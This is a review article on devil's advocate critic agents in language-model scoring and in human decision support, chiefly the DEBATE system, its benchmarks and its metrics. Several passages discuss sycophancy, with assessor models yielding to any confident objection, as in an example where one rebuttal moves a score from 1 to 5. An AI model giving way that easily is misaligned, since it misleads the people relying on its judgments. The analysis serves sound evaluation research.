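# Devil's Advocate Critics in Language Model Evaluation and Decision Support

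## What a devil's advocate critic does and how its effects are measured

A devil's advocate critic is an AI agent instructed to argue against a judgment, whether or not it would otherwise disagree. The judgment may be a language model's score for a piece of text, an AI system's recommendation to a person, or a choice a person has made alone. Researchers build these critics hoping that a forced objection will expose mistakes that a less critical reviewer would overlook. The practice comes from committees, where one member opposes a plan before the rest settle on it, and its benefits there may not carry over to AI systems.

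In an invented example, a language model reads a news article about a reservoir and a short summary of it, then rates the summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5. It gives a 4. A second model, instructed to attack that score, replies that the summary calls the reservoir's closure permanent, whereas the article gives a reopening date in March. The first model rereads the article, accepts the objection and lowers its score to 3. The first model is the assessor, which scores a text or picks the better of two answers. The second is the critic, which attacks the assessor's judgment. One objection and one reply make up a round, and a system may run several rounds.

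If the summary had no such error, the critic would still follow its instructions and object, perhaps that the summary leaves out the name of the water company. The assessor could then keep its score of 4 or mark down a good summary. The method works only if sound objections influence the assessor more than empty ones do, and nothing in the setup guarantees this. The wording of the critic's instructions matters because a critic can be told to object to everything or only where it finds a fault. *DEBATE* (Kim, Kim and Yoon, 2024), the best-known system of this kind, told its critic to "criticize the score as much as possible".

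Two comparisons help show whether opposition itself improves the assessor's scoring. The first is with a single-assessor baseline, in which the same model scores alone, without discussion. If the assessor does better with a critic than alone, however, the reason may simply be that it looked twice. The second comparison is therefore with a neutral agent, which discusses the score but isn't told to oppose it. Whatever the critic adds beyond the neutral agent is the effect of opposition. Kim and colleagues also ran this control, which they called MultiAgent.

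### What the critic attacks

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, call what a critic argues against the "target of objection". In their experiment, groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and an AI model gave each group a recommendation. The critic argued against either that recommendation or the group's majority opinion. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, instead challenged each participant's own choice. Participants sorted short news items into business, entertainment or politics. The system then highlighted the words that counted against the participant's choice and marked one alternative to consider, even when its own prediction matched that choice.

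Devil's advocate critics do not all push decisions in the same direction. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, a critic that attacks the AI's recommendation gives the person a reason to keep their answer, while a critic that attacks the person's choice gives them a reason to switch to the AI's. When the person and the AI agree, both critics push away from the shared answer, which helps only if that answer is wrong. How useful either critic is therefore depends on how often the person and the AI are each wrong and how often they are wrong together. Chiang and colleagues found that critics that argued against the AI changed how well groups used its advice, while critics that argued against the majority had no significant effect.

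When a critic challenges a model's score, another model has to answer, and it may respond differently from a person. A person may resist the objection, get tired or discount it as staged. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists sycophancy, the tendency of language models to be overly agreeable, among the causes of people's misplaced reliance on them. In a scoring system, the same tendency could make the assessor accept a bad objection. A critic might therefore improve a model's scores without helping a doctor or a jury.

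The accuracy of the judgments being criticized also matters. If 90% of them are right, a critic that always objects argues for the wrong side 90% of the time.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known argument for appointing a dissenter comes from Irving Janis, a Yale psychologist who in the early 1970s studied how President Kennedy's advisers came to approve the Bay of Pigs invasion. In *Groupthink*, Janis blamed a mode of thinking that takes over when "concurrence-seeking becomes so dominant in a cohesive in-group" that members stop appraising the alternatives realistically. One of his cases is Arthur Schlesinger, who objected strongly to the invasion in a memorandum to the president but didn't raise his objections in the meetings. Among other remedies, Janis proposed appointing a different devil's advocate for each meeting.

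Groupthink is famous, but an EBSCO overview cites Turner and Pratkanis, who argued in 1998 that no research had supported Janis's original model. The case for appointing a dissenter doesn't depend on that theory, because management researchers tested the practice directly. They usually compared it with the "expert approach", which *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes as basing strategic decisions on the preliminary analyses and proposals of staff experts. They often also tested dialectical inquiry, which sets a full counter-plan against the first plan, whereas a devil's advocate only criticizes the first plan. The early results of these studies conflicted.

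According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who did not. For groups, Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research found both techniques better than expert-based approaches without conflict. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-rising middle managers and found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that sought consensus, but accepted those decisions less.

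This is respectable evidence for the human technique, but it leaves open the most important question for the machine version, which is whether any advantage over the expert approach comes from the opposition or from the extra material. Someone who receives a proposal and a critique has more to think about than someone who receives only the proposal, and only a comparison with something like the neutral second agent can separate the two explanations. Another doubt, which applies only to people, is whether a dissenter who is playing a part persuades as well as one who means it.

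The mechanism Janis described is also social, because members fear breaking up a friendly group. A model that scores a text alone has no group to please, so the better analogy is with errors that several judges share. Jo, Lim and Zhang (2021) drew this analogy in *Devil's Advocate*, one of the first uses of a devil's advocate in language processing, three years before DEBATE. They worked with ensembles, in which several classifiers label the same text and pool their answers, and argued that classifiers of similar design can settle on a poor answer together, much as a committee does.

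Their remedy was a classifier that learns to be wrong. Two ordinary classifiers train on the true labels. The dissenter trains only on false ones, drawn afresh at random on each pass through the data. Jo and colleagues then freeze the dissenter and train the ordinary classifiers a second time with its scores mixed into theirs, so that they must learn to reach the right label in spite of the disturbance. An extra term in the training objective pulls the two ordinary classifiers towards each other. The ensemble's final answer is the label with the highest value of

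(sum of the ordinary classifiers' scores) − (the dissenter's score).

A label that the dissenter rates low thus gains ground, and a well-trained dissenter rates the true label lowest of all.

The gains across five datasets were small. The ensemble with a dissenter labelled 76.26% of Yahoo Answers questions correctly, against 75.33% for three ordinary classifiers with averaged scores. The figures were 98.84% and 98.83% on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, and the three ordinary classifiers scored 0.02 points higher on Yelp reviews. Adding a fourth ordinary classifier raised accuracy on the Yahoo questions to 76.37%, about as much as adding a dissenter did. Jo and colleagues concede that their method does not significantly outperform other ensembles.

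The dissenter did not improve the other classifiers on IMDB film reviews, which are either positive or negative. Jo and colleagues explain that with two labels there is only one way to be wrong, so a classifier that always picks the false label has learned the same thing as an ordinary one with the labels swapped. A critic that only contradicts the answer to a yes-or-no question therefore adds no new information. Jo and colleagues also had the true label of every training text and could train the dissenter to avoid it, whereas a language model critic that attacks a score of 4 isn't given the correct score.

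### Why models grade text, and what to check them against

Language models now produce far more text than people can read and rate. Older automatic measures, such as ROUGE and BLEU, compare a text with a reference word by word or phrase by phrase, so they underrate good paraphrases and can overrate bad sentences that use the right words. Later methods used pre-trained language models to account for context, but many depended on expensive human annotations. A large language model can rate text given only a description of the task and the quality to rate, which makes it easy to apply to new kinds of text.

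Kim and colleagues object that such a model favors certain structures or content in a text. They argue that a model working alone has no mechanism for catching these preferences, which is the gap a critic is meant to fill.

Researchers test an assessor by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same texts. Two benchmarks of human-rated texts recur in this field. SummEval contains machine-written summaries rated for fluency, coherence, consistency (whether the facts match the source) and relevance. Topical-Chat contains conversations that draw on a supplied piece of knowledge, rated for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (how a reply uses that knowledge). On SummEval, Kim and colleagues list an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.165 for one version of ROUGE and 0.533 for a single GPT-4 assessor, where 1 would be a perfect match.

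Agreement with human ratings is an imperfect measure of correctness. Raters disagree with each other, and a critic that spots a real flaw the raters missed will lower the assessor's measured performance.

### Measuring the effect on scores

Rank correlation shows how well the assessor's ordering of the texts matches the human ordering. It comes in two common forms. For Spearman's rho, rank the *n* texts once by human score and once by assessor score, and let *d* be the difference between a text's two ranks. Then, if no scores tie,

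ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall's tau works on pairs of texts. Let *C* be the number of pairs that the assessor puts in the same order as the human raters, and *D* the number that it puts in the opposite order. Then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Both coefficients range from −1, a complete reversal, to 1. Scores on a five-point scale often tie, and the usual software corrects for this. For Spearman's coefficient, it gives tied texts the average of the ranks they occupy.

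Root mean squared error, or RMSE, ignores order and looks at distance. With *a* for the assessor's score of a text and *h* for the human score,

RMSE = √( Σ(a − h)² / n ).

Zero is perfect, and a value of 1 means that the assessor typically misses by about a point.

Suppose human raters score three summaries 3, 4 and 5. One assessor scores them 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 3, 5 and 4.

| Assessor's scores | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | RMSE |
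|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3, 5, 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

The assessor that marks everything a point too low has a perfect rank correlation, but the one that confuses the two best summaries has a smaller RMSE. Which measure should guide the choice between them depends on the job. Order matters when picking the best of several summaries, while the level of the scores matters when rejecting every summary below 3, because the first assessor would reject one that the human raters would have kept.

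This matters for critics because an agent told to find fault is likely to push scores down. If the assessor alone would have given 3, 4 and 5, and the critic persuades it to give 2, 3 and 4, the RMSE rises from 0 to 1 while both rank correlations stay the same. Criticism may also correct an assessor that scores everything a point too high, and rank correlation will not show the improvement. Kim and colleagues report Spearman and Kendall correlations for SummEval, and Spearman and Pearson correlations for Topical-Chat. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, so it also stays the same when every score drops by a point.

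A harsh critic can create ties at the bottom of the scale. If the lowest possible score is 1 and the critic takes a point off true scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the results are 1, 1, 2 and 3. The tie lowers Spearman's rho from 1 to 0.95. Harshness therefore lowers a rank correlation somewhat when many texts are poor, but hardly at all when most are good.

A simple identity separates the two kinds of error:

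RMSE² = (average error)² + (variance of the errors).

For the scores 2, 3 and 4, the average error is −1 and the variance of the errors is 0. The assessor scored every text one point too low, so adding a point to each score would correct them all. For 3, 5 and 4, the average error is 0 and all of the RMSE comes from misjudging particular texts, which adding a constant can't fix. Reporting the average error alongside the RMSE shows whether a critic has changed how well the assessor distinguishes between texts or only how severe it is overall.

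None of these measures shows whether a verdict is stable. For that there is the consistency rate, the share of verdicts that survive a change which ought not to matter:

consistency rate = (verdicts that stay the same) / (verdicts tested).

In the most common test, an assessor picks the better of two answers twice, with their order reversed the second time, and the experimenter checks whether the same answer wins. If it does in 80 pairs out of 100, the rate is 0.80. An assessor that picks at random scores about 0.50, and one that always picks the first answer scores 0. A high rate does not show good judgment, since an assessor that always picks the longer answer scores 1. This measure differs from "consistency" in SummEval, which is a quality of the summary.

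### Measuring the effect on people

When the critic works with people, the question becomes whether they end up using the AI's advice well. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that reliance is a behaviour and not a feeling. A person can distrust a system and follow it anyway, to save time for instance, so a questionnaire about trust is no substitute for a count of decisions. Ma and colleagues count the two kinds of failure as follows:

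over-reliance = (wrong final decisions when the AI's advice was wrong) / (cases in which the advice was wrong)

under-reliance = (wrong final decisions when the AI's advice was right) / (cases in which the advice was right).

Ma and colleagues gave each participant 20 news items. Their more accurate AI was right on 90% of them, which leaves two items with wrong advice. Over-reliance was measured on those two items, so a participant's score could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Because their critic never stated a recommendation, "advice" in that condition means what the model would have predicted, which participants did not see.

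Other studies define reliance differently. *From Text to Trust* (2025) counts a decision as over-reliance only if it matches the AI's wrong answer. On yes-or-no questions, this gives the same result as Ma and colleagues' definition. With three news categories, however, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one, which only Ma and colleagues count as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found about ten that judge reliance by final decisions, as the formulas above do. Another ten look at cases in which the person at first disagreed with the AI, because a person who agreed from the start may not have relied on it. That reasoning is generally fair, but it suits some critics badly. It excludes cases in which the person and the AI begin with the same wrong answer and an objection leads the person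 to the right one, which is where the critic is most useful.

With the definitions of Ma and colleagues, the two rates also fix how often people end up wrong. If *w* is the share of cases with wrong advice,

share of wrong decisions = w × over-reliance + (1 − w) × under-reliance.

A hypothetical critic cuts over-reliance from 0.50 to 0.30 but raises under-reliance from 0.05 to 0.10. People's errors would fall from about 21% to 17% if the AI they use is right 65% of the time, but rise from 9.5% to 12% if it is right 90% of the time.

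## Running a critic against a scoring model

DEBATE divides scoring among three agents, all running on the same language model with different instructions. The Scorer assigns scores, the Critic challenges them, and the Commander relays messages between the two without judging. The Scorer and Critic never address each other directly. A language model can use earlier exchanges only if they are in its input, so the Commander passes along the task and the previous messages. Kim and colleagues based this arrangement on 1997 work by Colin MacDougall and Frances Baum on using a devil's advocate in focus groups.

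To rate one quality of one summary, such as its coherence, the system takes these steps:

1. The Commander gives the assessor the article, the summary, a definition of the quality and a scale, and asks for a score with reasons.
2. The assessor replies, and the Commander forwards the score and the reasons to the critic.
3. If the critic's reply contains the words "NO ISSUE", the discussion ends and the current score is final.
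4. Otherwise the Commander passes the criticism to the assessor, which gives a new score, and the critic examines that one in turn.

The discussion runs for at most a preset number of rounds. If the critic still objects after the last round, the assessor's latest score stands, so the critic can change a score only by persuading the assessor.

Kim and colleagues prompt DEBATE's critic to play devil's advocate, reason step by step and check whether the score is accurate. If it finds the score wrong, it must criticize as much as it can. The critic can agree with a score and stop, so it is less of a pure opponent than its name suggests. They also tried a longer prompt that called for incisive questions and hypothetical cases and let the critic stop only when it was absolutely sure of the score. The longer prompt barely changed the average Spearman correlation on SummEval, which was 0.601 compared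 with 0.597 for the original.

### One summary, scored three ways

In one example from the paper's appendix, the assessor scored the fluency of a short summary about a quarrel between the television pundit Paul Merson and the footballer Andros Townsend. The human score was 5, the highest possible. The assessor at first gave it a 1, because people's names were in lowercase and there was a stray space before an apostrophe.

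DEBATE's critic replied that a 1 was too harsh. It argued that the message was clear, the errors were small, and the summary quoted a tweet, where informal writing is normal. The assessor agreed and raised its score to 5. The critic then found no issue, and the discussion ended after one round. When a neutral second agent discussed the same summary, it suggested that a 1 might be debatable, and the assessor raised its score only to 2. G-Eval, a method in which one model scores alone, gave the summary a 1.

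DEBATE matched the human score here, but the exchange is less reassuring without that score for comparison. After a single objection, the assessor raised its score from 1 to 5, the bottom of the scale to the top, while granting that a perfect score might traditionally imply a text without errors. The text still contained the errors, and a determined critic could have attacked the 5 on the grounds the assessor had first given for its 1, but this one did not. The dialogue would have been the same if the assessor gave way to any confident objection.

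In the appendix's other example, a conversational reply about aliens, the critic's arguments lead the assessor to raise its score from 1 to 3, which again matches the human score. Because a critic argues against whatever score the assessor gives, it can push very low scores up as well as push others down.

### The results

The main baseline is G-Eval. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, gave a single model a description of the task, the criteria and a list of evaluation steps that the model had written itself, and asked for a number only. Models tend to answer in whole numbers, which cannot register small differences between texts. Liu and colleagues therefore weighted each possible score *s* by the probability *p(s)* that the model would give it:

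final score = Σ p(s) × s.

GPT-4 did not provide these probabilities at the time, so the researchers asked it for a score 20 times and used the frequency of each score instead. If 15 answers are 4 and five are 3, the final score is their average, 3.75.

The table gives average correlations with human ratings, Spearman's for SummEval and Pearson's for Topical-Chat, as Kim and colleagues report them.

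| Benchmark and model | G-Eval | Neutral second agent | DEBATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, GPT-4 | 0.533 | 0.507 | 0.597 |
| SummEval, GPT-3.5 | 0.387 | 0.350 | 0.472 |
| SummEval, Gemini Pro | 0.290 | not run | 0.421 |
| Topical-Chat, GPT-4 | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.735 |
| Topical-Chat, GPT-3.5 | 0.399 | 0.368 | 0.499 |
| Topical-Chat, Gemini Pro | 0.353 | not run | 0.450 |

With GPT-4, DEBATE also beat ChatEval, a system in which several models discuss a text and average their scores. ChatEval reached 0.528 on SummEval and 0.675 on Topical-Chat.

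DEBATE came first in 44 of 48 comparisons with rivals running on the same model, counting each quality, measure and model separately. All four exceptions were on Topical-Chat. With GPT-3.5, G-Eval did better on coherence by both measures (0.510 against 0.485 by Pearson, 0.500 against 0.430 by Spearman). On engagingness, the neutral agent had the higher Spearman correlation with both GPT-3.5 (0.523 against 0.480) and GPT-4 (0.729 against 0.705).

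The critic also did not make up for a weaker model. DEBATE running on GPT-3.5 scored 0.472 on SummEval and 0.499 on Topical-Chat, below the 0.474 and 0.552 scored by UniEval, an older evaluator built on the language model T5.

There is no sign that a poorly run G-Eval baseline made DEBATE look better than it is. Liu and colleagues published an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 for G-Eval with GPT-4 on SummEval, and Kim and colleagues got 0.533 when they ran it themselves. The baseline was worth checking because G-Eval is hard to reproduce. Kim and colleagues say that they could not replicate its published performance. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, could not recover the published figures even from the original code and GPT-4's released answers. They also noticed that the released prompt for fluency asked for a score from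 1 to 3, whereas SummEval's human raters used 1 to 5.

### Opposition or just a second agent?

G-Eval uses one agent where DEBATE uses three, scores each text without reconsidering, and gives no reasons. The last difference alone could matter a good deal. Chiang and Lee had GPT-3.5 rate the SummEval summaries under G-Eval's instructions and then under prompts that also asked for an explanation. Averaged over the four qualities, Kendall's tau rose from about 0.29 to 0.36. It rose even when the explanation came after the score and so could not have influenced it. Chiang and Lee suspect that a model asked to explain its scores picks ones that are easier to defend. On the same measure and benchmark, DEBATE with GPT-3.5 reached 0.447, compared with 0.320 for G-Eval. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different versions of GPT-3.5, but a single model asked to explain its scores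 might have captured about half of that gain.

The neutral second agent is therefore the decisive control, since its assessor also gives reasons, receives a reply and may revise. On SummEval, this control's average Spearman correlation was lower than G-Eval's by 0.026 with GPT-4 and 0.037 with GPT-3.5. Kim and colleagues describe the neutral version as at least on a par with G-Eval, which is true on Topical-Chat with GPT-4 but generous elsewhere. Replacing the neutral agent with the critic on SummEval added 0.090 with GPT-4 and 0.122 with GPT-3.5, so the reported gain on this benchmark came with the opposing role rather than with the presence of a second agent. On Topical-Chat with GPT-4, the second agent added 0.040 and the opposing role a further 0.079. These two effects can't be separated for Gemini, because the neutral version was never run on it.

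The control is imperfect. The neutral agent's prompt asks whether the score is "really accurate", which already hints at doubt, and gives the agent an easy way to stop if the score seems acceptable. The critic's prompt adds an instruction to reason step by step. A neutral agent that is easily satisfied will also end the discussion sooner, so the assessor may get fewer chances to revise. Some of the apparent effect of opposition could therefore come from more reasoning or more rounds. Counting the rounds each version used would help to separate these effects.

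DEBATE could also have made a comparison that needed less computation, by correlating the assessor's first scores with the human ratings. In every discussion, the assessor gives a first score, with reasons, before it receives any criticism, so these scores would have provided a true single-assessor baseline with the same model and prompt. The results table does not include this correlation.

### More rounds and a tie-breaker

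Kim and colleagues varied the maximum number of rounds, using GPT-4 on SummEval. Agreement with the human ratings improved on average as the maximum rose, levelled off at four rounds and fell slightly at five.

Some levelling off is expected because discussion stops once the critic reports that it is satisfied, so raising the cap from four to five affects only the summaries still in dispute. The fall at five is small and comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence that long discussions do harm. The early improvement is more useful to someone building such a system, because it suggests that a single exchange like the one in the Merson example does not give the full benefit.

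DEBATE also tests a different ending, in which a fourth agent, the Tie-Breaker, steps in if the critic is still objecting at the cap. It reads the discussion log, takes a side and sets the final score. Adding it to the neutral version improved results, but not to DEBATE's level, while adding it to DEBATE gave the best performance. The Tie-Breaker acts only on unresolved disputes, so the assessor's last score must sometimes have been wrong in those cases, and a fresh reader of the same arguments could do better. This is a reason to doubt the rule that the assessor's latest score stands in hard cases.

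These tests, like Kim and colleagues' test of milder critics, used SummEval, the same benchmark as the main result. Anyone who adopts four rounds and a tie-breaker because they did best there should test both on other texts.

### Why did Kendall's tau rise so much?

With GPT-4 on SummEval, DEBATE's lead over G-Eval was 0.064 by Spearman's rho but 0.125 by Kendall's tau. The difference is surprising because both measure agreement about order. Ties may explain it, since DEBATE's assessor gives whole numbers on a five-point scale, while G-Eval was designed to avoid ties.

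Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, list six existing versions of Kendall's tau that differ mainly in how they treat ties. The version in common use is

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_a)),

where *C* and *D* are again the pairs that the assessor orders correctly and incorrectly, *T_h* is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, and *T_a* the number tied only in the assessor's. Pairs tied in both drop out.

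Suppose human raters score four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4. An assessor with fine-grained scores confuses the middle two and ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, which gives a rho of 0.80 and a tau of 0.67. A coarser assessor cannot tell the middle two apart and gives them the same score, which gives a rho of 0.95 and a tau of 0.91. The second assessor is no better at ordering the middle pair, but a tie lowers both coefficients less than a mistake does, and the difference is larger for tau. In the extreme case, where humans and assessor each use only two different scores, rho and tau are equal.

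When Liu and colleagues replaced G-Eval's weighted scores with plain ones, the average rho fell from 0.514 to 0.502 while tau rose from 0.418 to 0.446. They warned that the higher tau did not mean the evaluator was better.

Ties may also explain DEBATE's result, but this is an inference that only the individual scores could prove. The published averages allow a partial check. If ties are responsible, tau should be about as close to rho for DEBATE as for other systems that give whole-number scores. The table shows tau divided by rho on SummEval with GPT-4, calculated from the figures of Liu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues.

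| System | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, weighted scores | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| G-Eval, plain scores | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Neutral second agent | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| DEBATE | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

On consistency and fluency, DEBATE's results look like those of any system with many ties, as expected when it gave the top score to 85% of summaries for consistency and 88% for fluency. On coherence and relevance, DEBATE spread its scores over the whole scale, much as the human raters did, yet its tau is still almost as high as its rho. That is not true of the neutral agent or plain G-Eval, so ordinary whole-number ties do not seem to be enough to explain it. Perhaps the critic made scores bunch together within each article, which would not show in the overall distribution, or perhaps the calculation treated ties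 differently. Either way, the gain in tau is a poor measure of how much the critic helped, and the smaller gain in rho is the better one to quote.

Rho is undefined when all the scores in a group are the same. On SummEval, researchers calculate it for the 16 summaries of each article and then average over 100 articles, so an article whose summaries all get the same score usually drops out of the average. With 88% of fluency scores at the top of the scale, this would happen by chance to about 13 articles in 100. Deutsch and colleagues showed with machine translation that sorting an evaluator's scores into a few whole-number bins could raise its average tau by a wide margin, because the difficult groups dropped out of the calculation. They note that Spearman's and Pearson's coefficients can be distorted in the same way.

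### What the correlations leave out

DEBATE's critic was told to criticize as much as possible, but the final scores on SummEval were not much harsher than human ones. Kim and colleagues report how often DEBATE and the human raters gave each score. Averages calculated from those distributions are 3.44 for DEBATE and 3.41 for the humans on coherence, and 3.79 and 3.77 on relevance. DEBATE averaged about a tenth of a point lower than the humans on consistency and fluency. Whether the critic changed the average scores is unknown, because correlations don't measure this and there is no matching distribution for the assessor alone.

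Average scores can be similar even when some individual scores are far apart. DEBATE gave the lowest fluency score to 7.7% of summaries, and the human raters gave it to 0.6%. If the human raters had given a 5 to the other 7% or so, those four-point errors alone would push the RMSE above 1. Two sets of scores can also have the same distribution and disagree about every text, so the distributions don't establish the close alignment with human raters that Kim and colleagues infer from them.

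More basically, nobody judged whether the criticisms were sound. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they examined the discussions only through examples and have yet to evaluate them quantitatively. Such an evaluation would label each objection as sound or unsound and count how often the assessor changed its score in response to each kind. The correlations show that final scores agreed better with human ratings, but not that the assessor can tell a sound objection from an unsound one. Its scores might have improved because the first ones were often wrong in a way that almost any challenge would correct, as with the 1 for missing capitals.

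The evidence on reliability is also limited. The results come from one run, with the models set to give the most predictable answers. Kim and colleagues repeated five randomly chosen cases 20 times to check that the results did not vary. This tests whether the system gives consistent results on the same cases, but doesn't show how much the averages would change with a different hundred articles.

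### The claim since 2024

The GPT-4 in these experiments was a preview version from November 2023, several generations behind the models of late 2026. A better assessor might leave less for a critic to correct, or might be better at dismissing bad objections. The 2024 results don't show which, because the gain over G-Eval was smaller with GPT-4 than with the two weaker models on SummEval but larger on Topical-Chat.

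Later work has mostly repeated the claim. For example, the survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) accurately reports the paper's claim that DEBATE outperformed earlier single-agent evaluators on both benchmarks, but adds no evidence for it.

*CourtEval* (Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar, 2025) proposed a system that adds a defender to answer the critic and used DEBATE as a baseline, but its GPT-4o figures cannot count as independent support for DEBATE. On SummEval, it lists an average Spearman correlation of 0.592 for DEBATE and 0.517 for G-Eval. Kumar and colleagues label the figures as their own reproductions, yet all eight of DEBATE's correlations, two for each quality, equal the GPT-4 values from 2024 multiplied by 0.992, to three decimal places. ChatEval's eight fit the same factor, and G-Eval's eight fit a factor of 0.97. Whatever produced this pattern, fresh runs on a different model would scatter,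 with some correlations higher and others lower. The results with Llama-3.1-70B, which also dates from 2024, are 0.421 for DEBATE and 0.342 for G-Eval, but the 2024 paper has no corresponding figures to check them against.

There is no known re-run of DEBATE on a model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest test is *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which scored 700 SummEval summaries with six models, including versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5. The average Spearman correlation was 0.458 for a single assessor, 0.447 for a discussion between two neutral judges, and 0.409 for a discussion between a strict judge and a lenient one. This reverses the 2024 pattern, in which the opposing role helped and the neutral discussion lagged behind. However, Song and colleagues were not trying to replicate an earlier system, and the most important difference from DEBATE may be that they average the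 two judges' scores. An overly strict judge therefore lowers the final score even if it doesn't persuade the other judge.

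## Choosing how strongly the critic should object

Kim and colleagues found that DEBATE's agreement with human raters improved as its critic became harsher. They ran DEBATE on SummEval with GPT-4 and four versions of the critic, which they called plain, weakly negative, moderately negative and strictly negative. The plain version is the neutral second agent of the main experiment, and the strict version is DEBATE's usual critic.

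The prompts make the two middle steps hard to interpret. The weakly negative critic is told to play devil's advocate and offer constructive criticism if it has any. The moderately negative critic, which is meant to be harsher, is told to assess the scores "leniently" and comment if it finds anything wrong. Only the strict critic is told to criticize as much as possible, so the clearest comparison is between the strict prompt and all the milder ones. DEBATE's longer prompt, which went further still, did about as well as the usual one. These results all come from one model and one benchmark.

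### A strict judge and a lenient judge

Song and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in August 2026. Their system uses two judges, one strict and one lenient, rather than a critic in DEBATE's sense. Each judge scores the text, then reads the other's scores and reasons and revises its own. They do this four times, and the final score is the average of the two.

The strict judge of summaries assumes that the summary has flaws, and its prompt adds "Prove otherwise." The strict judge of essays may give no more than 3 out of 5 without specific evidence of quality. The lenient judge gives the benefit of the doubt and normally starts at 3 or above. Song and colleagues tested these judges with six models: GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. In the main experiment, the same model served as both the strict and the lenient judge. The texts were the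 700 SummEval summaries and 600 Korean essays, 100 on each of six topics, which two trained raters had marked for content, organization and expression.

The table gives averages over the six models. The lenient judge's mean scores are calculated from its reported distance from the human average.

| Arrangement | Essays: mean score | Essays: RMSE | Essays: ρ | Summaries: mean score | Summaries: RMSE | Summaries: ρ |
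|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | – | – | 4.29 | – | – |
| Single assessor | 3.35 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.94 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 0.973 | 0.499 | 3.67 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 0.582 | 0.478 | 4.23 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
| Two neutral judges | 3.25 | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.96 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient judges | 2.90 | 0.935 | 0.424 | 3.83 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
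| Strict and lenient, scores hidden | 2.77 | 1.040 | 0.399 | 3.67 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

The discussion between strict and lenient judges did worse than a single assessor on every measure. On the essays, RMSE rose from 0.644 to 0.935 and Spearman's rho fell from 0.504 to 0.424. On the summaries, RMSE rose from 0.682 to 0.813 and rho fell from 0.458 to 0.409.

The strict judge working alone shows how much of this comes from the prompt. Its scores were far too low, but it ranked the texts almost as well as the single assessor did, and the small differences in rho could easily be chance (p = 0.54 on the essays and 0.21 on the summaries). RMSE² equals the squared average error plus the variance of the errors, so we can roughly separate the two, though only roughly because the inputs are averages over six models. On the essays, removing the average shift leaves a typical error of about 0.63 for the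 single assessor, 0.62 for the strict judge and 0.73 for the two judges in discussion. Adding three quarters of a point to each of the strict judge's essay scores would therefore restore most of the lost accuracy. The same correction would not fully fix the discussion's scores, because the discussion also made more mistakes about particular essays.

### Why the consensus was so low

When scoring alone, the strict judge gave the essays an average of 2.73 and the lenient judge gave them 3.57. The midpoint was 3.15, but the judges' average after discussion was 2.90. Their scores were then only 0.18 apart on average, so the lenient judge must have come down by about 0.6 points while the strict judge went up by about 0.1. On the summaries, the midpoint was 3.95 and the average after discussion was 3.83, with the lenient judge coming down by about 0.36 points and the strict judge going up by about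 0.12.

The prompts for the later rounds suggest a reason. They tell each judge to accept only points that it can verify in the text, and a flaw is easier to verify than the absence of one. The strict judge can quote a clumsy sentence, and the lenient judge has instructions to accept real flaws and to lower any score it gave without evidence. The lenient judge can't prove that the essay is generally sound by quoting a sentence from it. This is an inference from the wording of the prompts, and Song and colleagues did not test it.

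They put more weight on a different asymmetry, that the lenient prompt moved scores only about a tenth as far as the strict one. But they measured both movements from the human average, and the models were already harsher than the human raters when given no role. Relative to the single assessor, the lenient prompt raised the summary scores by 0.29 points and the strict prompt lowered them by 0.26. The strict prompt had a clearly larger effect only on the essays, where it lowered scores by 0.61 points while the lenient prompt raised them by 0.23. This objection doesn't affect the finding that the consensus fell below the midpoint, because that finding doesn't depend on where the measurement starts.

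Hiding the judges' scores from each other raised RMSE to 1.040 on the essays and 0.994 on the summaries, and the judges finished further apart. This is evidence against another possible explanation, anchoring (the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen), because hiding the scores should have helped if the judges were anchoring on them. Song and colleagues conclude that the scores help the judges coordinate. But their method of hiding scores also replaced every number in the judges' written reasons with a placeholder. This may account for some of the loss, because facts in a news summary are harder to check without dates or quantities.

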